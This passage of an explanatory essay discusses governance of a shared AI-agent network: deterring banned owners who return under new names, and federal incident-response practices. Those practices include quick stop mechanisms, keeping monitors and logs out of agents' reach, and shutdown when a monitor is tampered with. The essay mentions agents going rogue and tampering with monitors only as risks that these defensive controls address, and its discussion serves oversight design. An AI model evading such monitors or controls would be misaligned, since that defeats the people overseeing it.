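The operator can compare new applicants with owners it has banned. A shared bank account or private key is strong evidence of a connection. Similar writing is weak evidence, since thousands of agents may use the same model. A shared internet address is also weak evidence, since it may only mean that two owners use the same hosting company. A weak match should lead to a closer identity check rather than an automatic refusal.

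Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied returning cheats in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. If everyone has to keep the same name, players can punish a cheat in later meetings, which makes cooperation worthwhile. But a cheat can return as a newcomer if new names are free, and nobody can tell the cheat from an honest newcomer.

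Friedman and Resnick showed that players in this situation can't do substantially better than to treat all newcomers worse until they have built a good record. This removes the advantage of starting again, but honest newcomers are treated worse even if nobody cheats.

On a shared network, dues could take the form of low limits or payment in advance. Cheating and returning stops being profitable when:

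dues + cost of a new identity ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose a cheat can take $200 from a partner before the operator bans the account, and new identities are free. To deter cheating, the limits on newcomers must then cost each one at least $200 in lost business. If 200 owners join each year, these dues total $40,000. A cheat who returned every week would take $10,400 a year, so the dues would be worth their cost if they deterred four such cheats. If identity checks raised the price of a false owner to $100, as in the earlier example, dues of $100 would be enough.

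Dues can't deter a fraud worth $50,000, because no honest newcomer would pay dues high enough to do so. The operator can instead reduce the possible gain, for example by capping a new owner's payments at $200 until the owner has completed some deliveries.

Friedman and Resnick also proposed identifiers that each person could obtain only once per setting. A trusted intermediary would issue them without being able to link a person to a particular identifier. Newcomers would no longer have to start at a disadvantage, because a cheat couldn't return as a newcomer. Personhood credentials use a similar idea. However, a person whose only identifier has a bad record can't start again even after reforming, so bans on such a network should usually have an end date.

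Network operators could also share lists of banned owners, but then one operator's mistake could shut an honest haulier out of every network. A shared entry should include the reason for the ban and the result of any appeal, and each operator should decide for itself whether to ban the owner.

### The federal incident practices

The recommendation to replay incidents comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The document contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. CISA said it was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.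 Many of the recommendations would also work for network operators.

| Stage | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, build ways to stop agents quickly, and hold drills |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do, and keep monitors and logs out of its reach |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, stop the agent automatically, and revoke credentials it accessed |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified software, and test the controls before restarting |
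| Report | Notify affected parties, and the government where the law requires it |

The response stage includes pausing similar agents. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* says this should depend on how severe the incident is. On the invented network, the operator could restrict every agent registered with the same model while it investigates. The agencies also want shutdown policies for times when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. An operator could do this by holding large payments whenever its monitoring is down.

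In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) criticizes the practices for neglecting outside victims and the identity layer, which includes the accounts and credentials that give agents access. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, so he has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more protection.

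The document does cover outside victims. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. According to National Law Review, this includes notifying third parties that were not the agent's final target and sharing timelines and transcripts with victims' response teams. But Parnes's criticism is fair on one point, because these recommendations are for the organization whose agent caused the harm. A warehouse that finds strange changes in its stock records would have to work out that an agent made them, and whose agent it was, before it could use the right reporting channel.

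His criticism about identity is weaker. None of the ten practices is titled "identity", but the agencies recommend least privilege, credential management and revocation. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer to NIST's report on protecting identity tokens. Unlike Parnes, BeyondTrust's expert called identity the guidance's strongest subject, although the document rarely uses the word. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has an interest in this too.

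In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance for organizations that use AI agents. CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend giving each agent a verified, cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials.

The operator of a shared network can help outside victims more easily than most companies, because it has a registry of agents' owners and a log of what each agent did. It should publish an address where people who aren't members can report harm, then check the log and contact the agent's owner. If the warehouse can say when the strange changes happened, the operator may be able to find the agent within minutes, provided the requests went through its gateway.
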